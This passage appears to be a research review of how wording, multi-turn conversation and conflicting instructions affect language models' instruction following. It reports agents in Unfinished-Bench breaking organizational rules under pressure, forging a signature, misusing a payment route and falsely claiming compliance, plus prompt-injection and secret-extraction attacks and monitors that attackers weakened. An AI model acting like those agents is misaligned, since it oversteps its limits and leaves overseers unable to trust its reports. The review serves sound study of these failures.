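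Wordings A and B have the same accuracy, so a researcher who used only those two would report a spread of zero. Yet switching from A to B changes the result for questions 3 and 5. Over thousands of questions, such changes may cancel out in a model's average, but the wording can still change the result for a person who asks one question once.

Adding variants can widen the spread and lower the other two measures, but never the reverse, so studies with different numbers of variants are hard to compare.

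### Early tests of format and paraphrase

Sclar and colleagues (2024) used a method called FormatSpread to change only formatting details such as separators, capital letters and spacing. They found accuracy gaps of up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a thesis on training models to be less sensitive to such changes. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) instead reworded the instructions. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with more than 6.5 million evaluated cases in total, and found that rewording changed both the models' scores and their rankings.

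Larger models were not reliably more consistent across wordings. Sadrieh cites a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues in which Llama 2 70B scored about 45 points higher with the best wording than with the worst. Its scores varied slightly more across wordings than those of the 7-billion-parameter version. All of these models are several generations old. The 76-point gap is the largest that Sclar and colleagues found, not a typical one.

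### Brittlebench

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, ran similar tests on newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks in four ways:

- word-level changes, such as typos, extra spaces, and split or merged words;
- padding, which puts quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt;
- added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase;
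- paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote.

An alteration counted as preserving the meaning if the question kept the same correct answer and all the information needed to reach it. A language model judged samples of every type of alteration, and three expert annotators also checked the types most likely to damage the question, such as typos and deleted words. The altered question kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the cases judged.

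The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost under the most harmful alteration of each kind, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
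| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are worst cases, so a typical typo or stray line break lowers performance less. The paper's headline figure, a drop of about 21%, matches the padding result for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models tested. Padding hurt the two commercial models much less than the open-weight ones, but word-level changes hurt both groups about equally. More reasoning might have helped GPT-5, but it made little difference to Claude Opus 4.5. When Claude wrote out its steps, its average loss from three of the most harmful word-level changes fell only from 2.79 points to 2.38.

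Models also perform worse as faults in a prompt accumulate. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, some pairs of alterations cut Qwen3 8B's accuracy by up to about 45%, and the result depended on which alteration came first.

A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, counting even swaps between two models with nearly equal scores. Romanou and colleagues also report rank correlations, which equal 1 when the order stays the same and 0.94 when only two neighboring models trade places. The correlation averaged 0.87 to 0.91 for split words and for spaces around punctuation, but only 0.63 to 0.67 for added quotation marks and line breaks. These additions must have moved some models by more than one place, because the correlation would be 0.83 even if all six models traded places with a neighbor.

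Romanou and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in right and wrong answers came from some questions being harder than others, and how much came from the same question getting different results in different variants. The variants accounted for about half of the variation in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits because the researchers ran each variant only once, so any randomness in the answers is counted as an effect of the variants.

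Paraphrases did little harm to any model in the table except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may really be robust to free rewording. Alternatively, paraphrases written by a language model may be easier to answer than the originals, because they use more standard language or because models do better on text that models wrote. In support of the second explanation, they cite a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues, in which instructions paraphrased by people consistently lowered the scores of older models. A test that relies on model-written paraphrases may therefore underestimate how much users' own wording matters.

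### Rewording instructions that a program can check

Multiple-choice accuracy is weak evidence of whether a model obeys a word limit. To test how reliably models follow such instructions, Dong and colleagues built IFEval++, which adds nine altered versions to each IFEval prompt: three rephrasings, three with an unrelated requirement that isn't scored, and three with a changed detail. A model passes only if it meets every scored requirement in the original and all nine altered versions. To screen out faulty versions, the researchers gave GPT-5 mini each prompt and the code that would score it. In a trial, this check caught 898 of 900 prompts with deliberate errors.

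GPT-5 did best of the 46 models, but its pass rate fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4% on the sets of ten. Llama 3.3 70B, the best open-weight model, fell from 92.1% to 71.0%, and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B fell from 58.0% to 22.2%.

Much of this fall comes from requiring GPT-5 to pass all ten versions. If it had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each one, it would pass all ten only about 66% of the time. It did better because its failures clustered in the same sets. The drop therefore doesn't show that the altered versions were harder than the originals, but the 78.4% figure gives a realistic idea of how often a user could vary a request ten times without a failure.

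The rephrased versions are the clearest test of prompt sensitivity. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings for 90.4% of the prompts. For another 5.5%, or about 30 prompts, it met the constraints as first worded but broke at least one after a rephrasing. The pass rate corresponding to the 90.4% was 88.7% when details were changed and 86.5% when a requirement was added. By default, the models always chose the most probable next token, which limits the role of chance.

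Slightly changing a number in an instruction can also affect whether a model follows it. In a pilot experiment, Dong and colleagues took 48 prompts with a length requirement and varied the length from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make Qwen3 8B fail many prompts that it had passed, even though any response that satisfies the first limit also satisfies the second.

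Two Qwen models rated their confidence before responding, and the ratings predicted success barely better than chance. Generating several responses and keeping one that passes helps much more. With three attempts per prompt, Qwen3 4B outperformed Llama 3.3 70B with one. This method requires a program that can check whether a response passes, and such programs exist for word counts but not for most requests.

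### A medical case

In medicine, a wrong answer caused by a question's wording can harm patients. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on altered questions from MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. All five models are far older than the best models of December 2026.

One question describes a 72-year-old smoker with a cough, wheezing and a barrel chest, and asks for the diagnosis in a JSON object with fields named "answer" and "explanation". With the original wording, the model correctly chose chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and used the right field names. After some words changed, it gave the same diagnosis but used different field names, so software that expected "answer" would have found nothing. After the sentence structure changed, it chose pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) and again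 used the wrong field names. Alkaeed similarly reports that, more generally, the models handled most synonyms but often failed when the sentence order changed.

This case shows that rewording can break the format without changing the answer, which a test of accuracy alone would miss. It is weak evidence of how often either failure happens. Alkaeed attributes the wrong diagnosis to a disruption of the model's attention mechanism, but a changed answer isn't enough to identify the cause. Some of the substitutions are also doubtful. Software chose them by measuring the similarity between terms, and in one example it replaced "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument. A clinician would probably have rejected that replacement.

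### Whether the scoring creates the sensitivity

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the sensitivity to wording in earlier studies comes from the scoring. Many of those studies either searched the response for an answer in a fixed format or compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options, without looking at a written response. Either method can mark a model wrong when it would have given the right answer in a different form, so a new wording that changes only the style of the answer can lower the score.

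Hua and colleagues put questions from six benchmarks to seven models, using 12 prompt templates. They scored the answers in two ways, by comparing the probabilities of the options and by having an LLM judge read the written answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% when they compared probabilities. With the judge, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, but that can't be right with such a small deviation. A range of 1.7 points would fit.) The average correlation between rankings of four open-weight models rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge.

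The results for mathematics support their explanation. The conventional scoring program for mathematics could already recognize equivalent expressions, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's, with correlations of about 0.96 for both. Stability therefore depends on whether the scorer accepts every correct form of an answer, which a good program can do as well as a language model.

Gemma's 65-point range was nearly as wide as the largest range reported in FormatSpread, but it almost disappeared with better scoring. This is strong evidence against taking the largest gaps in older studies at face value. Some of the losses in Brittlebench may also come from scoring, since the models had to answer with a letter and an altered prompt could make them answer in another form.

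But the same paper contains evidence that wording still changes individual answers. Human annotators graded responses to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect, which Hua and colleagues present as a sign of stability. For the other 27%, whether the model answered correctly depended on the template. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, that share was 48%. Neither rigid matching nor random sampling can explain these differences, because humans graded the responses and the models always chose the most probable token.

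Average accuracy can stay flat despite these changes if each template helps on some questions and hurts on others, as with wordings A and B in the table above. Sadrieh found this pattern in four models. On average, 54% of the variation in results for individual examples came from how well particular templates suited particular examples. Usually no template was consistently the best or worst, so there may be no wording that works well in general.

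IFEval++ provides another reply, since its programs count words or look for commas regardless of how the model phrases its response. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) offer weaker support in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*. They gave Qwen-Plus 12,000 instructions in 11 versions each and had Grok 4 Fast grade the responses from 1 to 100. Scores varied between versions even with an LLM judge. However, some versions deliberately added vagueness or unrelated text, which can make a task harder, and the judge's inconsistency adds to the variation. Xie and colleagues also report that instructions with higher average scores varied less, and call this a scaling law. A simpler explanation for at least part of this pattern is that scores close to 100 have little room to vary.

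Studies therefore disagree largely because they use different measures. With fair scoring, rewording a prompt usually has little effect on a recent model's average accuracy, but many individual answers still change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Format has similarly uneven effects on how models follow long lists of rules, and Eliav found no reliable advantage for markdown.

### One request spread over several messages

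People often start with a rough request and add details as they go. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, first published in 2025, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model gets the details of a task over several messages instead of all at once. They took complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split them into pieces they call shards. In the split version of one arithmetic problem, the user first says only that Josh sold his home and asks how much profit he made. Later messages add that he paid $80,000 for it, spent $50,000 on repairs, and raised the value by 150%.

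GPT-4o mini played the user. It had the whole instruction and revealed at most one piece per message, choosing the piece that best fit the conversation so that it could respond to questions from the model being tested. Another component checked each reply for an attempted answer and scored any it found. The conversation ended when an answer was correct or the pieces ran out, and the model got credit for its best attempt. This gave the split version an advantage, since the single-message version allowed only one attempt. A manual review of several hundred conversations found that simulation errors disadvantaged the model in less than 2% of them.

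Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including Python code, database queries and summaries, and ran every conversation ten times. Average scores fell from about 90% with the full instruction to 65% when it was split. They also give the average drop as 39%. A fall from 90% to 65% is a relative drop of only 28%, so the 39% is probably an average of the percentage losses for each model and task.

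Splitting an instruction also means rewriting it, so *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* includes a control in which models received all of the pieces together as a bulleted list. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, models scored about 95% as high on this control as they did with the full instruction. Most of the loss therefore comes from spreading the pieces over several messages, and only a small part comes from the rewriting.

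Laban and colleagues use the 90th percentile of a model's scores over the ten runs of an instruction to measure its ability on a good run, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles to measure its unreliability. Splitting the instruction lowered the good-run score by 15% but increased the gap by 112%. Most of the models could still solve the task on a good run, but they solved it much less reliably.

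They attribute the lower scores to models answering too early. A model that knows only that Josh sold his home may guess the missing figures, produce a full solution, and then rely on it when the real figures arrive. Forgetting over a long conversation can't be the main problem, because scores dropped even in two-turn conversations.

*Found in Conversation* (2026) adds evidence that training can recover much of the accuracy models lose when instructions are split across messages. The method trains a model to wait until it has the details, then answer as it would if they had all come in one message. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on split instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%. The evaluation has only about 100 instructions per task, but the margins of error for the two results don't overlap.

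Laban's team has also repeated the test on newer models. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. The biggest improvement was in Python tasks, where some models lost only 10% to 20%. The overall progress may be smaller than it looks because, as The Decoder describes it, the new test compares split instructions with the bulleted list, whereas the original 39% was measured against the full instruction. If models score 95% as high with the list as with the full instruction, the old drop relative to the list would have been about 36%. The test also predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

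Laban suspects that the losses are larger for real users than in the simulation, because real users change their minds. When a conversation goes wrong, the team recommends asking the model to summarize all the requirements, then starting a new conversation with that summary.

### Instructions that have to last for fifty turns

In Laban's test, the user keeps adding to one task. Users may also give a standing instruction, such as to answer in at most 100 words, and then ask about other things. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested how long models keep following such instructions, using 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. They collected 1,446 constraints from real chats, keeping those that suit many tasks, that models rarely satisfy by accident, and that different LLM judges usually assess the same way. The simulated users then asked questions about their daily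 activities while the constraints stayed in force. The researchers tested ten open-weight models and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

When the first message contained one constraint, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. When it contained three, accuracy fell by 38%. When the three constraints arrived one at a time, accuracy fell by 63%, but this overstates the effect of time because the first turn had only one constraint to meet. In a fairer comparison, which starts once both kinds of conversation have all three constraints, models did worse if the constraints had arrived separately.

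Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did best and lost no more than 12% with a single constraint. With three constraints, it ended below 60%, whether they came together or separately.

In another version of the test, the user replaced the constraint every five or ten turns. Accuracy returned to its first-turn level with each new constraint, even at turn 41, and then fell again, often faster than it had at the start. Models can evidently follow a new instruction late in a long conversation, but they have trouble with instructions given many turns earlier. If a model has a small context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), a constraint from the first message may have dropped out of the input. That can't explain why accuracy still fell by 27% in a version with constraints added or replaced at random, where every active constraint was at most 15 turns old.

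The judge's errors make the scores too low. When Canaverde and colleagues tested it on responses with known labels, it correctly classified 98.8% of violations but only 88.3% of compliant responses. If its errors were independent, a model that always met three constraints would score only about 69%. But the judge assessed each turn separately, so these errors should lower the scores throughout the conversation, not just at the end.

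### Conversations that end after three failures

A fixed 50-turn conversation is too easy for some models and far too long for others. In *One Battle After Another*, Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025) let each conversation continue until the model failed three turns in a row, assuming that a real user would then give up. The formula printed in the paper swaps success and failure, but the rule is clear from the text. In their benchmark, EvolIF, the simulated user adds, changes and drops constraints, switches topics and returns to old ones. Programs check nine of the 12 groups of constraints, and a judge checks the other three.

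| Model | Average turns before the end | Turns with every constraint met | Longest run of such turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 14.1 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 16.4 | 11.4 | 7.2 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.6 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 2.8 |

GPT-5 met every constraint in 73% of its turns. If each turn had an independent 73% chance of success, three failures in a row would take about 68 turns on average. They took 19, so one failure makes another much more likely. This is unsurprising because a constraint the model has just broken usually still applies in the next turn. Jia and colleagues also found that even GPT-5 succeeded only 29% of the time right after a failure. The stopping rule lowers that figure somewhat, since every conversation ends with three failures in a row.

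Conversations ended most often around turns 4 to 5 and 11 to 12. Jia and colleagues interpret these peaks as points where the accumulated topics and constraints become too much for the models. A simpler explanation for the earlier peak is that no conversation can end before its third turn, so all the models that struggle from the start drop out soon after it. Jia and colleagues' interpretation fits the later peak better.

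### How ten turns can show no effect and fifty a large one

ComplexIF found no detectable difference between conversations of four and ten turns, which is compatible with the falls in SEQUOR. If SEQUOR's 26% fall with a single constraint were spread evenly over the conversation, the fall between the fourth and tenth turns would be only about 3%. Sampling error could easily hide a difference that small.

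In ComplexIF, the earlier replies in a conversation are fixed text from strong models. In SEQUOR and EvolIF, each model continues from its own replies, so a reply that breaks a constraint stays in the conversation as an example that later replies may copy. To separate the effect of this copying from the effect of conversation length, researchers could give a model 50 turns of compliant replies that it didn't write and then test whether it still follows the instruction.

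## Experiments that set an instruction against another instruction or a habit

Researchers can also test an instruction that conflicts with another instruction or with a habit from training. For example, a user's request may break an operator's rule, or a user may want a wrong answer from a model that is in the habit of choosing the right one. Most of the experiments so far had no such conflict. Failure is harder to define when there is one, because a model that ignores one instruction may be correctly following a more important one.

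### The instruction hierarchy

If a company's system prompt tells an assistant to respond only in English and a user then asks for the last answer in French, the assistant can't follow both instructions. Under the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2024, the system prompt outranks the user, so the assistant should stay in English. The ranking also matters for security, because a web page or email that the model reads may contain an attacker's instructions, which is called prompt injection.

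In *IHEval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on 3,538 examples, with and without conflicting instructions. To measure ability at the tasks, they also put all the instructions into one message with no conflict. GPT-4o scored 91.9% on this version and 70.0% when a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher-ranked one. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 92.3% to 14.0%, so its failures had little to do with ability. Models followed the higher-ranked instruction more often when it was strictly worded and less often when the competing instruction was, although tone has no place in the ranking. Explaining the ranking in the system prompt raised Llama's score only to 17.1%.

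*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on conflicting instructions. Overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of cases where it conflicted with the user's request, but followed the user's request in only 69.6% of cases where it conflicted with tool output.

### Position and role

A system prompt differs from a user's message in that it comes first, the software marks it as a system message, and it often reads like a company policy. To separate these effects in *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) built 1,080 scenarios with instructions that can't both be followed, such as naming data fields in camelCase or in snake_case. They tested 14 open-weight models on the same sentences in different positions and types of message.

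When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one, depending on the model. When each instruction had its own message, the range was only 23% to 63%. When an operator's rule at the start of the conversation conflicted with later instructions, every Qwen model followed the later instructions in most cases, even though the rule was in the system prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss models usually followed the rule when they acted at all.

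In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, every model followed the operator's rule less often when it came in a real system message (or the equivalent for gpt-oss) than when the same text, labeled as operator policy, came first in a user message. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 points. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports that, of eight models, some favored the system prompt, some favored the user, and in others the system prompt had no special effect. This variation may be why Eliav's long lists of rules worked better in the system prompt for some models and in the user's message for others.

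### Three stages at which a model can fail

If the assistant answers in French, the answer alone doesn't show what went wrong. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, used reasoning traces to find out. They divide the process into three stages, and the English-only rule can fail at any of them:

- **Identification.** The model has to find the relevant instructions. It fails here if its trace plans a French translation and never mentions the English-only rule.
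- **Resolution.** The model has to rank the instructions correctly. It fails here if its trace mentions both but concludes that the user's latest request comes first.
- **Realization.** The model has to carry out its decision. It fails here if its trace correctly concludes that the answer must stay in English, and the answer is in French anyway.

Kariyappa and Suh tested the same conflict on Gemma 4 31B. The model stayed in English 61.7% of the time when one unrelated exchange separated the rule from the request for French, and never when there were eight. When they asked it whether the request conflicted with an earlier instruction, or whether its answer had broken one, it almost always answered correctly, so it could still find the rule when told to look for a conflict.

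The main experiment took conflicts from IHEval and put zero, four or eight unrelated exchanges between the system prompt and the user's conflicting request. At each length, 541 conflicts were over rules such as word counts and capital letters, and 1,860 were over security, in which the user tried to extract a secret or gain access. The models were Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A program first checked each response. An LLM judge then removed failures in which the system prompt hadn't clearly required what the program tested. The judge read each remaining trace and recorded whether the model mentioned each instruction, recognized the conflict and ranked the two instructions correctly. A fixed rule used these labels to identify the first stage that had failed.

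The stage at which failures were most common depended on the model and the task. On formatting rules, Qwen failed mostly at resolution when the two instructions were close together, and increasingly at identification as the conversation grew. Gemma's few failures also shifted toward identification. On security, Qwen failed more often than the others, mainly at resolution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed mainly at realization, and slightly more often in longer conversations. Gemma rarely failed, however long the conversation was.

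In one realization failure, the system prompt defined a secret access code, "noragrets", and banned it from all responses. The user asked for pseudocode describing the system prompt. The model wrote in its trace that it must not reveal the access code, but then included it in the pseudocode.

The share of identification failures may be too high. By the paper's definition, a trace that mentions both instructions but not the conflict between them is a resolution failure, but the rule used to sort the traces, given in an appendix, counts it as an identification failure. A model may also take account of an instruction without writing it down, and the judge would then record that instruction as missed.

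### Having the model check for conflicts

Since models are good at detecting conflicts when asked, Kariyappa and Suh tested two ways of asking them. An input monitor runs the same model a second time, in parallel, to look for a conflict in the conversation. If it finds one, the system discards the draft answer, adds a warning and starts again. An output monitor checks the completed draft against the higher-ranked instructions and has the model rewrite it if necessary.

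The output monitor reduced failures on formatting rules by 81% to 99% across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. Even a fixed reminder of the hierarchy cut these failures sharply, although a similar reminder had barely helped in IHEval. The new reminder came after the conflicting request instead of before it, and the models were newer. Either difference could explain the improvement.

On harmless requests, the input monitor increased Gemma's median response time by 17% and the output monitor by 48%. False alarms were rare for Gemma and GPT-5.3, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the output monitor gave unnecessary warnings on 20.8% of the harmless security examples.

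Both monitors were less effective when another model rewrote the attack up to eight times, using feedback from each attempt. The input monitor reduced successful attacks by 56% for Gemma, 45% for GPT-5.3, and less for Claude. In nearly all of the attacks that still succeeded, the monitor had detected the attack but the targeted model did not act on the warning.

### Agents under pressure to finish

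An AI agent, a model that works through many steps with tools, may come across rules that nobody put in its prompt, such as those in a company handbook or a software project's files. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when they can finish a task only by breaking such a rule. They simulated seven organizations with staff directories, documents, chat and work tools, and wrote 97 scenarios. In one, the agent has to pay out a research grant. The finance procedure requires two signatures, the payment has one, and nobody who could sign is available. The agent should do what it can, then stop and report the problem.

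Each scenario has three versions. The first puts the rule in a document, and the second puts it in the user's instruction. The third has no rule, which shows whether the agent will do the task when nothing forbids it. Lee and colleagues ran each of the first two versions with and without pressure to finish. To add pressure, they told the agent at the start to see the task through, and automatically reminded it to keep going whenever it stopped early, up to six times. A program checked whether the agent had changed the thing the rule protected, such as the unsigned payment. The table shows how often some of the 12 open-weight models broke the rule.

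| Model | Rule in a document, no pressure | Rule in a document, pressure | Rule from the user, no pressure | Rule from the user, pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.9% | 89.7% | 12.9% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 80.9% | 1.5% | 12.4% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 60.3% | 76.3% | 5.2% | 14.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.7% | 14.4% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 2.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
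| GLM 5.3 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 12 | 32.2% | 43.6% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Without pressure, six models broke document rules in 50% to 66% of runs and the other six in about 6% or fewer, so no model's violation rate was near the average. When no rule forbade the action, GLM 5.3 took it in 94% of runs, so its low violation rate wasn't a result of doing nothing. The study included no proprietary models.

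The agents had usually seen the rule they broke. In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under pressure, the agent had opened the relevant text before it first used a work tool. An LLM judge reviewed 98 of these violations and found that in 87 the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. Few of these violations were failures of identification, in Kariyappa and Suh's terms.

Lee and colleagues conclude that agents give more weight to rules from the user. This is probably part of the explanation, but the two versions also differ in difficulty. A user who states the rule also names the items it covers, whereas an agent that reads the rule in a document has to work out from the tools which items it covers. Of the 178 violations that the judge read across both versions, 37 were not deliberate choices, because they happened in a test run or by mistake.

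All 178 cases came from tasks on which the model broke the rule only under pressure. The table shows the most common reasons the agents wrote, and an agent could give more than one.

| Reason given for the violation | Share of violations |
|---|---|
| The user's goal | 83% |
| The opening instruction to finish | 42% |
| The automatic reminder | 37% |
| An exception applied | 30% |
| The tool allowed it | 23% |
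| The approver was away | 20% |
| The tool would block anything improper | 20% |

In 88% of the runs where the same models stopped on the same tasks without pressure, they cited the rule or the missing approval. Written reasons may not be the real causes, but a separate test suggests that the instructions to finish caused the extra violations. When the researchers replaced those instructions with just a line saying that the message was automated, violations differed significantly from the runs without pressure in only one of 24 comparisons. Half of the extra violations happened before any reminder arrived, so the opening instructions had an effect by themselves.

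In the grant scenario, Gemma 4 12B first tried to sign with an authorized person's name. The tool rejected this, and the model stopped and reported the missing signature. After the second reminder, it noted that a special payment route was only for payments a bank had returned, used the route anyway, and reported that it had followed the documentation. When the user stated the rule, the model kept refusing to pay despite all six reminders.

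In 60 of the 178 violations, the agent falsely reported that it had complied, and it disclosed the violation in only 67. Anyone who relied on the agents' own reports would have missed most of the violations.

### Requests that go against training

A model's training can also work against an instruction. Example answers in training data are usually correct and neatly formatted, so a model gets little practice at producing anything else. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse IFEval*, wrote 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, that go against such conventions. They include requests for:

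- computer code without comments;
- ten pieces of advice with no list and no paragraph breaks;
- answers to ten easy questions, with only five of them correct;
- an answer based only on a passage that wrongly names H. G. Wells as the author of *The Hound of the Baskervilles*;
- the answer to a multiple-choice question that has no correct option.

LLM judges scored the responses and, after some tuning, agreed with human experts 98% of the time. On the English questions, OpenAI's o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 scored highest, with 75.7%, 74.7% and 73.7%. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 34.4%. All four models date from 2025.

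Reasoning models generally did better, but not on every type of question. The next table compares two versions of Qwen3 235B on the English questions.

| Type of question | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately wrong answers | 21.9% | 58.4% |
| Unusual formatting | 21.7% | 57.9% |
| Deliberate typos and other flaws | 35.7% | 56.6% |
| No correct option | 34.8% | 5.9% |
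| All eight types | 40.3% | 54.2% |

The reasoning version did much worse when no option was correct. The smaller Qwen3 30B showed the same pattern, as did both models in Chinese. Training on problems with checkable answers may teach a reasoning model to always commit to an answer. Claude 4 Opus, for example, calculated that an empty cup weighed 75 grams, noticed that this wasn't among the options, and chose 45 grams.

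*Inverse IFEval* attributes the failures to training habits, but some of the tasks are also difficult in themselves. Putting exactly one typo in the first sentence, two in the second and three in the third requires careful counting, whatever the model's habits. The paper notes that four of five models scored around 90% or higher when only the best of 32 attempts at each question counted. This shows that the models can produce the right responses, but not that they are close to doing so reliably. A model with an independent 10% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 32 attempts about 97% of the time.

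### Familiar symbols with new meanings

Exam questions and technical documents sometimes redefine a familiar symbol. In ordinary Boolean algebra, AB means "A and B", A + B means "A or B", and A′ means "not A". *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) includes a question that redefines AB to mean A + B and asks for a simpler form of AB + A′B. Under the new definition, the expression means "A or B, or not A or B", which is always true, so the answer is 1 instead of the usual B.

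ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both answered B, while Claude Haiku 4.5 used the new definition. Claude made the same kind of mistake on another question, which described a NAND gate as giving 1 only when both inputs are 1. Claude used the ordinary meaning, under which the gate gives 0 in that case.

Claude and ChatGPT each answered 27 of the 30 questions correctly, and Gemini answered 24. Thota and colleagues conclude that reverting to the usual meaning was the most common error, but their detailed list of failures shows only one clear case for each model. All three models also failed two questions about memory circuits because they assumed a missing detail without saying so. The list includes eight wrong answers from Gemini, although Gemini's score implies six. The study is evidence that recent models sometimes ignore an explicit definition, but it's too small to show how often.

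### Separating ability from obedience

A model that ignores an unusual instruction may still be very good at the task itself. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) measured task skill and instruction following separately by giving models each question twice, once with an ordinary instruction and once with a contrary one. The contrary instruction asked for a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, the opposite sentiment of a text, or double the answer to an arithmetic problem.

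Their instruction-following failure rate (IFFR) counts only the questions that the model answered correctly under the ordinary instruction:

IFFR = P(*c* = *y* | *o* = *y*)

Here *y* is the correct answer, *o* is the model's answer under the ordinary instruction, and *c* is its answer under the contrary one. Suppose a model answers 80 questions correctly when asked for the right answer. If it still gives the right answer to 60 of them when asked for a wrong one, its failure rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%.

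Farajidizaji and Raina tested five sizes of Qwen3.5 with reasoning off and averaged the results over three wordings of each instruction. The table covers three of their nine datasets: ARC-Challenge (science questions), a set of social media posts and other short texts, and MultiArith (arithmetic).

| Parameters | Science accuracy | Science IFFR | Sentiment accuracy | Sentiment IFFR | Arithmetic accuracy | Arithmetic IFFR |
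|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 65.0% | 79.8% | 88.1% | 95.7% | 8.7% | 60.7% |
| 2 billion | 80.3% | 92.1% | 89.8% | 89.8% | 5.9% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 91.7% | 36.1% | 90.0% | 29.5% | 48.3% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 94.5% | 20.1% | 89.3% | 20.0% | 78.3% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 97.5% | 0.5% | 90.2% | 2.7% | 97.0% | 17.7% |

The sentiment task gives the clearest evidence that doing a task well and following instructions are different abilities. Accuracy was about 90% at every model size, but the rate of failure to follow the instruction fell from 95.7% to 2.7% as size increased. Larger models also followed instructions more often on the science questions, although the 2-billion-parameter model did worse than the smallest one. On MultiArith, the largest model returned the original answer more often than the 9-billion-parameter model did.

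The failure rate is less comparable across tasks than Farajidizaji and Raina suggest, because it counts every answer other than the original as obedience. A model that ignored the contrary instruction and guessed at random would have a failure rate of about 25% with four options and 50% with two sentiments. In arithmetic, its rate would be close to zero, because any number other than the original counts as a success, even if it isn't double the answer. This may explain why the 2-billion-parameter model appears to obey so well on MultiArith. Its rate there is also based on only about 11 questions, the ones it solved out of 180 under the ordinary instruction.

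Wording had a large effect on the medium-sized models. On a set of financial news sentences, the 9-billion-parameter model had an average failure rate of 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings. A spread that large means one wording had a failure rate below 10% and another had one above 80%. The format also made the task harder, because the researchers looked only at each response's first token for multiple-choice and sentiment questions. The model therefore had to find the right answer and reverse it without writing any steps. Models that reason first might do much better, as they did on the deliberately wrong answers in *Inverse IFEval*.

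### When a model should not comply

A model that keeps answering in English when the user asks for French passes a hierarchy test, but it would fail a test that checked only whether it followed the user's request. The studies also differ in how they let a model decline an instruction or object to it.

| Study | Situation | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| IHEval | A lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher-ranked one | Follow the higher-ranked one; some scoring allows a short explanation |
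| Unfinished-Bench | The task can't be finished without breaking a rule | Stop before breaking the rule |
| *Inverse IFEval* | No option is correct | Point out the problem |
| Thota and colleagues | Information is missing or contradictory | Point this out, or state the assumptions |
| Farajidizaji and Raina | The user asks for a wrong answer | Give one; most tasks leave no way to object |

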